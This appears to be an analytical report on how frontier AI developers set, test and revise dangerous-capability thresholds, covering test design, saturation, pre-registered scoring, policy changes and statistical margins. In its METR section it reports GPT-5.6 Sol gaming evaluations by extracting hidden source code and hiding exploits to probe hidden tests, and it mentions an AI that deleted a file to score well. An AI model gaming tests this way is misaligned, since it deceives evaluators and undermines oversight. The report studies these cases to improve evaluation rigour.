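A cutoff on the average score would treat the models alike. Irregular's method separates them, because model X's success rate falls to 10% at a difficulty level of about 4.2, while model Y's is still above 10% on the hardest tasks available. If the real attack resembles level 5, model Y is the dangerous one.

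A model's level depends heavily on the chosen success rate. At 50% instead of 10%, model X's level would fall from 4.2 to 2.9. A low rate makes sense when an attacker can keep trying without penalty, because ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. A higher rate is reasonable if one failure would alert the defenders.

Irregular acknowledges that reducing the curve to one number loses information. The method also requires ranking tasks soundly by difficulty. Researchers who built one AI evaluation from hacking-competition tasks rated each task by how long the first human team took to solve it. But Gekker and colleagues note that some codebreaking tasks take a long time only because a computer has to try every key.

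A capability level also has no consequences until somebody connects it to a threat. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware. Astra did better than its predecessor at the Easy, Medium and Hard levels, but it left most Medium and Hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the Elite level. OpenAI still judged that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The two findings are compatible because the threshold isn't tied to the Elite level.

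Gekker and colleagues think a capability threshold should be reasonably convenient to measure, correspond strongly to the threat, and be easy to resolve, meaning that experts who see the results should agree on whether the model has exceeded it. They want any argument about what the threshold means to happen while testers are designing the evaluation. Their own threshold, damage in 10% of attempts, meets all three criteria well if the simulated network is realistic.

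It is much harder to tell whether a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on whether the model can functionally replace rare expert talent. In tests of Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below the threshold, but asked what higher number would have put it above. Without an answer, outsiders can see the figure rise between releases but can't tell how far a model still is from the threshold.

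### Combining several tests

When refusals were counted as correct, Astra scored above three of its four High cutoffs in biology and below the fourth, for ProtocolQA. The developer needs a rule for turning mixed results like these into one decision. It could decide that a model has reached the threshold if it scores above at least one cutoff, or only if it scores above all of them.

Suppose each of four tests flags a dangerous model 80% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the number of flags the developer requires has these effects.

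| Tests over the cutoff needed to trigger safeguards | Dangerous models falsely cleared | Safe models causing a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| any one | 0.16% | 34.4% |
| at least two | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| at least three | 18.1% | 0.37% |
| all four | 59.0% | 0.01% |

Under the any-test rule, a dangerous model is cleared only if all four tests miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. Under the all-tests rule, it is cleared if even one test misses it, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. Adding tests therefore makes false clearance more likely if developers require every test to flag the model. Requiring two flags produces fewer errors of both kinds than a single test, which has a false-clearance rate of 20% and a false-alarm rate of 10%.

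However, tests of the same capability tend to miss the same dangerous models. Suppose that one dangerous model in ten has an ability that none of the four tests covers, and that each test still misses 20% of dangerous models overall. The any-test rule then falsely clears about 10% of them, instead of the 0.16% expected if the tests missed models independently, and adding more tests of the same kind would barely lower that rate. All four of OpenAI's High tests concern laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated tests. Gekker and colleagues recommend covering varied kinds of task but keeping some overlap, because overlapping tests show when a model was lucky or unlucky on one of them.

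METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones, uses the any-test rule. A model counts as below the threshold only if it scores below every listed cutoff, and the draft sets those cutoffs well below human experts' scores. This produces many false alarms, but a false alarm leads first to more intensive testing, which burdens a developer far less than withholding a product. The same rule would be harder to defend if one high score blocked a release.

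Counting flags makes less sense when the tests measure different steps of an attack. Irregular points out that a threat usually has several possible routes, each requiring its own set of capabilities, and that a model poses the risk if it has all the capabilities for any one route. Suppose an attacker can enter a network by phishing (tricking an employee) or by finding a software flaw, and must then move from the first machine to others (lateral movement). A model that is good at phishing and lateral movement can carry out the attack, but one that is good at phishing and finding flaws can't, even though each passes two of the three tests.

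The sensible rule is to treat a model as reaching the threshold if it has every capability required by at least one route. A developer can then clear a model by showing that it lacks one capability that every route requires. But this depends heavily on having identified the routes correctly. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that an attacker might combine two models, each supplying what the other lacks.

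OpenAI classified Astra as High as a precaution because of the three results above their cutoffs, without applying a fixed rule. A rule requiring every result to be above its cutoff would have cleared Astra because of its ProtocolQA score, even though that test covers well-known published procedures and Astra scored above the experts' 80th percentile on unpublished ones.

### Easy tests and saturated tests

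Passing a test that is much easier than the real task doesn't show that a model could carry out the task itself. If a model completes each of ten steps 90% of the time, it scores 90% on a test of the separate steps but gets through the whole sequence only 35% of the time.

One of Astra's tests for the Critical biology threshold involves SHP2, a human protein. The model received laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small changes to the protein and had to predict the rest. OpenAI set the cutoff at an average R² of 0.60, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time. Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI describes the task as more constrained than open-ended design and argues that a poor result may therefore indicate limited capability. That is reasonable, but a later model's score of 0.65 would be only weak evidence that it could design a pathogen, because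 someone designing a new one would have to decide what to change and would have no such set of measurements to learn from.

Some tests are unrepresentative because a model can do well on them without the ability they are meant to measure. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task in which an AI system had to reproduce the contents of a file. The system deleted the file, returned nothing and received a nearly perfect score. They also mention hacking competitions that include general programming puzzles, such as finding a path through a maze. A model could reach a cutoff on such a set of challenges without being much use to an attacker.

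A test becomes saturated when every new model scores near the top. It then no longer distinguishes a model slightly above the cutoff from one far above it, and each new model exceeds the cutoff whether or not the danger has grown. Astra scored 90%, with refusals counted as correct, on the 60-question test of tacit knowledge, which has a cutoff of 80%. OpenAI says this test may be saturated and is considering retiring it.

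Whether refusals count as correct can decide whether a model reaches the cutoff on this test. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model with the same weights as Astra but fewer restrictions on what it answers. It scored 78.3% without counting refusals as correct and 85.0% with them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). On 60 questions, that is 47 and 51 correct answers, or one below the cutoff of 48 and three above it.

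Saturation can also cause a false clearance if the cutoff is set higher than any model can score. For example, if a fifth of the answers in the answer key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score about 80%, and a cutoff of 85% will never trigger.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that a version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead of people. Those are good reasons to doubt that the model is dangerous, but they don't show that it is safe. OpenAI was more cautious in biology, where it kept Astra in the High category despite suspecting that two of the tests were saturated.

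Developers that don't replace a saturated test have to rely more on judgement. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained in July 2026 that Anthropic's autonomy tests were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of a remedy. OpenAI has been adding biology tests, including one in its November report on GPT-6.2. The model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and plan how to check the results (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This task is closer to making a weapon than answering multiple-choice questions is, but a simulation can't test whether a novice could do the same work by hand.

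## Fixing the cutoff before the test and changing it afterwards

Testing a model involves many choices that reasonable people could make either way, such as whether to count refusals as correct and whether to drop a test that looks saturated. Whether GPT-Rosalind-6 reached a cutoff depended solely on how refusals were counted. A developer that makes these choices after seeing the scores can pick the combination that lets it release the model, without misreporting anything.

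### How choosing afterwards raises the error rate

Suppose a developer has five defensible versions of a test, which differ in the tasks they include or the number of attempts they allow. Each version wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the developer picks one version in advance, the chance of false clearance is 10%. If it runs all five and relies on any version that clears the model, the chance rises to 41%, because the probability that all five flag the model is only 0.9⁵, or 59%.

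| Versions to choose from | Chance of false clearance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

Choosing this way has the same effect as requiring every test to flag a model before safeguards apply, except that the rule is unwritten and outsiders may see only the version the developer reports. In practice, versions of a test usually share tasks, or even the same runs, so their errors overlap and the increase is smaller.

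A developer can raise its chance of clearing a dangerous model without planning to run several versions of a test. Suppose the test flags a dangerous model 90% of the time, and the testers look for faults in it only when the result is inconvenient. After each flag, they find something to correct and run the test again, and the corrected version has an independent 10% chance of clearing the model. The overall chance of false clearance is then 10% + 90% × 10%, or 19%, even if every correction is a real improvement. It would have stayed at 10% if the testers had looked equally hard for faults after a clearance and always relied on the corrected version.

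Commercial pressure makes such one-sided checking likely. By the time results arrive, the company has paid for the training, may have told customers when to expect the model, and may know that a competitor is about to release a similar one. Before the test, nobody knows which scoring rule will favour release, so staff can debate the rules on their merits.

A promise made in advance can also change how a company prepares. Anthropic (2026) says its early policy led it to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, because staff came to treat such safeguards as launch requirements. This is the company's own assessment, from the post announcing that it was loosening the policy.

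### One set of runs and three time horizons

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the result depended most on the scoring rule. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The eWeek article *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this doesn't indicate how long a model can keep running.

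METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. It also hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

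| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR warned that it did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. If a developer had set a cutoff of 50 hours, the model would have fallen below it under the standard rule and above it under either of the other treatments.

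Counting a cheating attempt as a failure makes sense because the model hasn't shown that it can do the task. But the model might have succeeded honestly if it had tried, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although for a cybersecurity threshold the ability to break into the test environment is itself worrying. Leaving the attempts out is a compromise, but in this case it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a long time horizon.

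METR had a standard rule before it tested Sol, so readers know which of the three figures it would normally have reported, but the rule did not make that figure reliable. Counting cheating as failure does little harm when a model cheats occasionally, but can badly distort the result when it cheats often. A plan written in advance therefore needs to state when the test no longer counts, such as when the model cheats in more than 5% of attempts. It should also specify the prompts and exact task wording, because METR believes they affect how often models cheat.

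METR still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of other leading models, and that Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR drew on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but METR gives no cutoff for this other evidence, so a reader can't tell what result would have changed the conclusion.

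### What to write down in advance

The table shows what a developer could commit to before testing the model in the earlier example, which used 100 network tasks and a cutoff of 50%.

| Item | Example of a commitment |
|---|---|
| Tasks | The 100 network tasks. Testers may drop a task as broken only if skilled people can't complete it either. |
| Elicitation effort | A version of the model that doesn't refuse, the best available tools, and three weeks of work on prompts and further training. |
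| Scoring | Ten attempts per task, with a task solved if any attempt succeeds. Cheating counts as failure, and cheating in more than 5% of attempts makes the result inconclusive. |
| Cutoff | 50% of tasks solved. |
| Margin | Ten percentage points, so only a score of 40% or less counts as below the threshold. |
| Who decides | A named committee with an outside member, on which the product team has no vote. |
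| What follows | At 40% or less, release with ordinary safeguards. Above 40%, stronger safeguards before release. After an inconclusive result, no release until a repaired test gives an answer. |

A test plan can easily leave out how much effort testers must put into elicitation. Testers can then stop improving their prompts and tools while the score is still comfortably below the cutoff. The response to a high score matters as much as the score itself. If a company fixes its cutoff but not what it will do when a model crosses it, the company can admit that a model crossed the cutoff and then decide that its existing safeguards are enough.

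A developer can keep dangerous tasks secret and still prove that it did not alter the plan. It can give a dated copy to an outside body or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file. The fingerprint is a short code that stops matching the file if anyone changes the text. If the plan turns out to be flawed, the developer can report the result under both the original and the corrected rules.

OpenAI sets performance levels for its automated tests in advance, but its Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the threshold has been crossed or ask for deeper investigation. Because the group can also consider how sound each test was, it could look for faults only in the tests where the model reached those levels. This would be less likely if reviewers rated the quality of each test before seeing any scores.

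Anthropic objected to detailed advance commitments in version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026. It wrote that AI is developing too fast for it to specify which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold. It instead asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is low, and admits that people may differ greatly on what makes a good one. Anthropic's objection is a good one against fixing tests years ahead, because models come to score near the maximum on them and acquire abilities that nobody thought to test. It is much weaker against writing a plan a few weeks before testing a particular model, when the developer already knows which tasks it will use. That short-term plan is enough to keep the error rate at 10% instead of 41%.

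### Anthropic's early autonomy threshold

Thresholds that last for years are harder to keep fixed, and one of the earliest led to a dispute over whether it was a limit or only a warning. Anthropic's 2023 policy required stricter ASL-3 safeguards for a model with early signs of the ability to copy itself and survive without human help. It defined these signs as a 50% success rate on tasks in an appendix, which listed five as examples and placeholders that would almost certainly change. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 Opus, it called 50% on a suite of five tasks a "yellow line".

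*Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong post, criticised Anthropic for treating a limit as a mere warning. In the discussion that followed, an Anthropic employee replied that the company used "yellow line" for the score beyond which it could no longer rule out the dangerous capability. The employee said this score should be lower than the "red line", at which the capability would definitely be present, and that passing it should be enough to trigger the stricter safeguards. On this account, only the terminology had changed. The critic answered that the policy made 50% the definition of an ASL-3 model and mentioned no further judgement.

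Another participant compared the documents and concluded that the limit had always applied to a wider range of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, and that the five listed tasks were only a sample of these. The critic accepted this and retracted the accusation. Anthropic conceded that its policy was ambiguous and that under one reading it would have had to amend the policy before changing the tasks.

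The retraction settled whether Anthropic had broken a promise, but not whether the warning line was useful. A model that could pass exactly half of the wider range of tasks would have a 50% chance of passing two or fewer in a random sample of five, and so of reaching the limit without triggering the warning. A warning line set at the same level as the limit gives no advance warning unless the five tasks are easier than the rest. According to the employee, the models were still far from the thresholds, so the ambiguity had no practical effect. If a model had scored 60%, Anthropic would have had to decide what its own policy meant while a release depended on the answer.

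In October 2024, Anthropic replaced the 50% rule with a new threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company or to dramatically accelerate AI progress. A member of SaferAI, an organisation that assesses companies' risk management, objected that this removed the numbers and left room for "shifting goalposts". Others in the discussion agreed that the policy had become vaguer, but pointed out that the old number was attached to placeholder tasks and had never been very precise.

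### What Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 changed

The February 2026 revision, version 3.0, went much further by ending the original promise to pause if safeguards were not ready. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* calls that promise a binary trigger. Version 3.0 kept a list of capability thresholds but made the full response to them a recommendation for the industry, separate from Anthropic's own plans.

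The difference is largest for the automation of research. The industry recommendation calls for a strong argument that even attackers backed by the most capable states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan was to attempt ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical development work and publish reports on its progress. A company could complete that whole plan and still be unable to make the argument.

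One of Anthropic's two main reasons was that it had found thresholds set in advance "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

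The other reason was competition, which Anthropic thinks could make it harmful for one developer to pause alone. The company also doubted that any developer could meet the highest requirements alone, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND called the strongest level of security "currently not possible". Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

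These reasons support different changes. Ambiguous tests are a reason to improve the tests or to act at a lower score. Anthropic had been doing the latter by applying stricter safeguards whenever it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold. Competition is a reason to weaken the response, and would have been one even if the tests had been perfect. The two reasons are connected, because acting on an unclear result sets a developer back far more when the required response is a pause. But uncertainty about the tests does not by itself justify dropping the promise to pause.

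Critics also disputed what Anthropic had promised. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, another LessWrong discussion, one participant said Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on what other companies did, and had said only that the company might revise the policy as it learned more. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says the commitments Anthropic abandoned include a promise not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He also reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, defended it and considers the earlier strategy of specific commitments a mistake. In Anthropic's favour, it published its reasons, made the change before reaching the higher levels, and acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and others race ahead, had not yet arisen.

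The new policy depends heavily on whether outsiders find Anthropic's arguments convincing. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. But METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. The evidence that persuaded it included its own evaluations and the lack of any public report, since the model's release, that the model had automated a key field. Some of the evidence that justified the release therefore became available only afterwards.

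### OpenAI's exception for rivals and its unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

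The clause leaves the capability threshold where it is but can reduce the safeguards required when a model crosses it. Writing the conditions down in advance is better than inventing an exception when a rival releases a model, because outsiders can check whether OpenAI followed them. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold. The requirement that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's is also a weak limit. If OpenAI's filters stop 99% of dangerous requests and the rival's stop 60%, OpenAI could weaken its filters until they stop only 61% and still meet the requirement. Only OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk would prevent so large a reduction.

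OpenAI has changed its thresholds as well as its safeguards. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, dropped persuasion as a tracked category because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. It also moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research and made self-improvement a separate category. OpenAI published reasons for each change, and *Updating our Preparedness Framework* calls the framework a "living document".

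More importantly, OpenAI had not specified in Version 2 what safeguards a Critical model would need, and promised to halt development at that level until it had done so. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it said it was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity under the existing version. It therefore had to decide which safeguards were sufficient when it already had a model that needed them, which is the situation an advance commitment is supposed to prevent. However, OpenAI did not use the rewrite to raise the threshold above Astra's capabilities.

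OpenAI seems not to have finished rewriting its Preparedness Framework. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, the company gave early guidelines for the evidence it should have before continuing a major training run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. In *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised the company's November account of how it manages risk. The summary mentioned stronger demands for evidence during training but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November 2026, which would leave the April 2025 version in force.

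### A threshold too vague to cross

A company has no need to revise a threshold if nobody can show that a model has crossed it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is open to this criticism. A model reaches it by being "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or by causing a "generational" improvement in models in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. The faster pace must continue "sustainably for several months".

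OpenAI does not define "superhuman". A model might write better code than any researcher at the company and still be worse than most of them at deciding which experiments are worth running. The speed criterion is also hard to apply, because it depends on comparing the size of one improvement with another. OpenAI's example is the step from its o1 model to o3, which at five times the 2024 pace would take four weeks instead of about twenty. Suppose a later step takes six weeks. If it is as large as the step from o1 to o3, progress is 3.3 times as fast as in 2024 and the model is below the threshold. If it is 50% larger, it would have taken thirty weeks in 2024, so progress is five times as fast and the criterion is met. There is no agreed measure that could tell these two cases apart. Investigators would also have to separate the model's contribution from the effect of hiring more staff or buying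 more computers.

Requiring a sustained pace adds a delay. If "several months" means four, the company will have made twenty months of progress at the 2024 rate before it can confirm that the criterion was met. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling the criterion a lagging indicator, but it does not define the "superhuman" agent that should serve as the leading indicator and give earlier notice. Anthropic's version 3.0 set a much lower threshold for automated research, two years of progress in one, but it also lacked an agreed measure of progress.

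The prescribed response can be just as vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, argues that nobody can tell how much assurance would satisfy OpenAI's standard for safeguards at the High level.

Evaluators can sometimes reach a finding even when a threshold is vaguely worded. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems" without saying how many, but the company still judged that Astra had crossed it. METR could also place Sol below the self-improvement threshold, because experts don't need exact terms to recognise a model they believe is well short of it. But when a model comes close, the result depends on how the company chooses to read the wording. A cautious company can read it strictly, while one that wants to release the model can wait for proof that the threshold has been crossed,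 which the vague wording makes almost impossible to provide.

### When a revision is legitimate

A caption in The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, a 2026 opinion piece, claims that nine of the twelve leading AI companies set thresholds and then moved them under competitive pressure. The caption doesn't name the companies or a source, and the count can't be traced to one, so it is not good evidence of how common the practice is. It also matters which changes the count includes, because some make a policy stricter, as when Anthropic added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes.

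Some early thresholds deserved correction. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were little more than chat programs, and the policy's autonomy test consisted of placeholders. A company that kept such a rule forever would restrict harmless models or miss dangers it had not foreseen. But if a company raises a threshold whenever a model reaches it, the threshold never constrains the company. If a developer's cutoff were 50% and its next three models scored 52%, 61% and 70%, it could raise the cutoff to 55%, 65% and 75% in turn, with a plausible reason each time, and never delay a release.

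A developer's decision to raise a threshold is less likely to be justified if a model has just reached that threshold. As an invented example, suppose half of all thresholds are too low and the rest are correct, and developers notice and raise 60% of the low ones whether or not a model is near. If commercial pressure also leads them to raise 30% of the correct thresholds that a model has just reached, two thirds of the increases made at those times are justified. If they raise only 5% of the correct thresholds when no model is near, 92% of the increases made then are justified. A change made under pressure therefore needs better evidence than the same change made a year earlier.

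The best evidence for changing a cutoff comes from something other than the model awaiting release. For example, a trial showing that novices gain nothing from models that score 50% would be a good reason to raise a 50% cutoff, whoever was about to release a model. Finding faulty questions in the test is also a good reason to change the cutoff, provided the developer would have looked for them if the model had scored low. A competitor's release may reduce what the developer can achieve by holding back, but it doesn't show that the capability is less dangerous. A developer that changes its cutoff for this reason should say so and not present the change as an improvement in measurement.

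A developer that changes a threshold after the test should publish the old and new wording, its reasons, and whether the current model would have crossed the old threshold. Without that last item, readers can't tell whether the change affected the release. Applying the new rule only to later models would remove most of the incentive to change it for one launch. An exception might be reasonable if the old test is plainly broken, but the developer should then need someone else's consent.

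That person should come from outside the company, because everyone inside has an interest in the release. In the 2024 discussion of Anthropic's policy, an Anthropic employee said he knew of no third party able to carry out such an audit. A respondent from METR acknowledged that its capacity was limited, but said companies' reluctance to share access and information was the bigger obstacle. Outside evaluators still depend on the companies they evaluate. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's report on Sol, and the company had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says the review did not alter its conclusions, but that the public should not regard the evaluation as formal oversight. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside experts to review its risk reports in some circumstances, but they can only criticise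 the company's decision. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether each leading developer's safety arguments are adequate.

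## Why a score below the cutoff needs a margin, and how much random error requires

A developer that fixes its cutoff in advance and never moves it still has to decide what a score just below the cutoff means. In the network task example, the model solved 44 of 100 tasks and the cutoff was 50. The developer wants to conclude that the model can't automate break-ins at the level the threshold describes. The score supports that conclusion only if four premises are true.

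| Premise | How it could be false in the example |
|---|---|
| The tasks represent the threat. | The simulated networks are harder to break into than the ones criminals would attack. |
| The score is not low by chance. | The model would solve half of all tasks of this kind, but these 100 happened to include more of the ones it can't do. |
| Elicitation was adequate. | An attacker with better prompts and tools could get the same model to solve 52%. |
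| Nothing will raise the model's ability before the next test. | Three months after release, somebody publishes software that lets the model solve 55%. |

The six-point gap must exceed the combined errors in all four premises. Suppose bad luck lowered the model's score by two points, weak prompts lowered it by three, and new software later adds one. Each error is small, but together they put the model's real ability at the cutoff. A model that scored 15% might suffer from the same kinds of error, but they would have to total 35 points to change the conclusion. Testers are also much more likely to notice a fault that lowers a score by 35 points than one that lowers it by three.

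### The inability argument, step by step

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this reasoning for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear and aviation companies have long used safety cases. The template is for an inability argument, which has to hold even if the model has no safeguards.

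The developer starts from the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and breaks it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. It first lists the ways an attack could happen, with the attacker, method and target for each. In the template's main example, a person with some technical background but no expertise uses the model to find and exploit software flaws in critical infrastructure. The model might make this person as effective as a cybersecurity apprentice. Goemans and colleagues tell developers to examine at least the easiest attacks, because a model too weak to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

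The developer then chooses tasks to stand in for the attack, such as hacking-competition challenges, and finds out how non-experts and apprentices score on them. Finally, it tests the model and reports that the score was no higher than the apprentices'.

Each step from a broad claim to a narrower one needs a supporting claim that the step is sound. The developer must argue that the tasks are strong indicators of real ability, that the scores separate one level of skill from the next, and that the testers did not under-elicit the model. Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", which are reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. Evaluators may have a commercial reason to pick tasks that the model does badly on. Attackers may keep their best elicitation methods secret. A government may use a private collection of software flaws to train the model further than the testers could.

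Goemans and colleagues recommend "sufficiently conservative capability thresholds" to guard against secret methods and private data, so that somewhat stronger performance in real use would not necessarily be dangerous. This amounts to a margin, but they don't say how large it should be. Their claim about the test result only compares two scores, and no separate claim deals with random error. They address later changes by having the developer watch for new kinds of attack and revise the argument, but acknowledge that nobody can take an openly released model offline.

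They also concede that the template treats each claim as completely true once evidence supports it, and suggest attaching probabilities instead. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the four premises in the table, and its doubts are independent, the probability that all four are true is 0.95⁴, or 81%. The chance of false clearance is lower than the remaining 19%, because a false premise doesn't always make the conclusion false. But when the gap is small, most false premises would make it false.

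Goemans and colleagues nonetheless described the acceptable level of risk in words, because they thought a number would suggest a rigour that nobody can yet achieve. This worry is fair for how well tasks represent a threat, where any probability would be a guess, but it is a weaker reason to avoid numbers for random error, which statisticians know how to calculate.

### The safety margin in the EU's Code of Practice

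The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, but companies that sign it must use a margin. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, requires signatories to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must apply these criteria "incorporating a safety margin".

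The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take into account "potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in three areas. The first is the source of the risk, for example if capabilities improve after the assessment. The second is the assessment, for which the chapter mentions under-elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. The third is the safeguards, which somebody might get around or switch off.

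This wording explicitly includes two of the four premises, adequate elicitation and the absence of later growth. It doesn't mention random error or unrepresentative tasks, but both are limitations of an assessment. Safeguards are irrelevant to an inability argument, which assumes there are none. The reference to past accuracy is especially useful because a developer can check it. If a company's last three assessments understated its models' capabilities by eight points on average, a score six points below the cutoff is not low enough in the fourth.

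The chapter doesn't specify the size of the margin or how to calculate it. It applies the margin to the judgement about risk, not specifically to a test score, so a developer could lower its cutoff, require a gap below it, or add an allowance to its estimate of the risk. The developer must give the EU's AI Office the details of the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Officials can then at least question the size of the margin.

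Anthropic's earlier policy, which used the phrase "sufficiently far away", was no more specific. According to the quotations in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic's executives decided whether the company had shown that it was "unlikely" to reach a threshold. Words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" are hard to turn into numbers for most of the premises, but not for random error.

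### How far chance can move a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends thinking of the tasks in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of similar tasks. The model's true success rate is the share of the whole set that it would solve. A different sample would have given a different score, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. For tasks that a model either solves or fails,

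standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is now the share of tasks solved and *n* is the number of tasks. For 44% on 100 tasks, this is √(0.44 × 0.56/100), or 5.0 percentage points. With 400 tasks it is 2.5 points, because quadrupling the number of tasks halves the standard error.

To allow for chance, the developer clears the model only if

score + *k* × standard error < cutoff.

The required margin is *k* times the standard error. The developer chooses *k* according to how often it is willing to clear a model whose true success rate is exactly at the cutoff. If *k* is 1.645, such a model is cleared about 5% of the time. The left side of the inequality is then called the one-sided 95% upper bound, because a bound calculated this way is at least as high as the true rate in about 95% of tests.

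With 100 tasks, the upper bound on the model's score of 44% is 52.2%. This is above the cutoff, so the developer can't clear the model. With 400 tasks, the upper bound on the same score would be 48.1%, which is below the cutoff, so random error would no longer prevent the developer from clearing the model.

Failing to clear a model doesn't mean it has reached the threshold. The corresponding lower bound with 100 tasks is 35.8%, so the true rate could be well below the cutoff or slightly above it. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on detecting objects with laser sensors, uses a separate outcome, "not determined", for such cases. According to the paper, this outcome can hide an exceeded limit. A developer with an undetermined result should therefore keep the stronger safeguards in place until further tests give a clear result.

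Those further tests need planning too. If the developer tests on 100 tasks and adds 300 more only when the first result isn't good enough, a model at the cutoff gets two chances to pass. The rate of false clearance then rises from 5% to between 8% and 9%, unless the developer uses a larger *k* at each stage.

Setting *k* to zero gives a plain comparison between the score and the cutoff. If a model's true rate is exactly at a cutoff of 50%, its scores fall above and below the cutoff equally often, so a plain comparison clears the model about half the time. A bigger test brings the scores closer to 50% but still leaves half of them on the wrong side. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, prove the equivalent result for factories, where inspectors approve a production process exactly at the required standard about half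 the time, however many parts they measure.

The table shows how often each rule clears models with different true success rates when the cutoff is 50%. The margin is 1.645 standard errors.

| True success rate | Plain comparison, 100 tasks | Plain comparison, 400 tasks | With margin, 100 tasks | With margin, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 97% | over 99% | 62% | 99% |
| 44% | 87% | 99% | 31% | 78% |
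| 50% | 46% | 48% | 4% | 5% |
| 55% | 13% | 2% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

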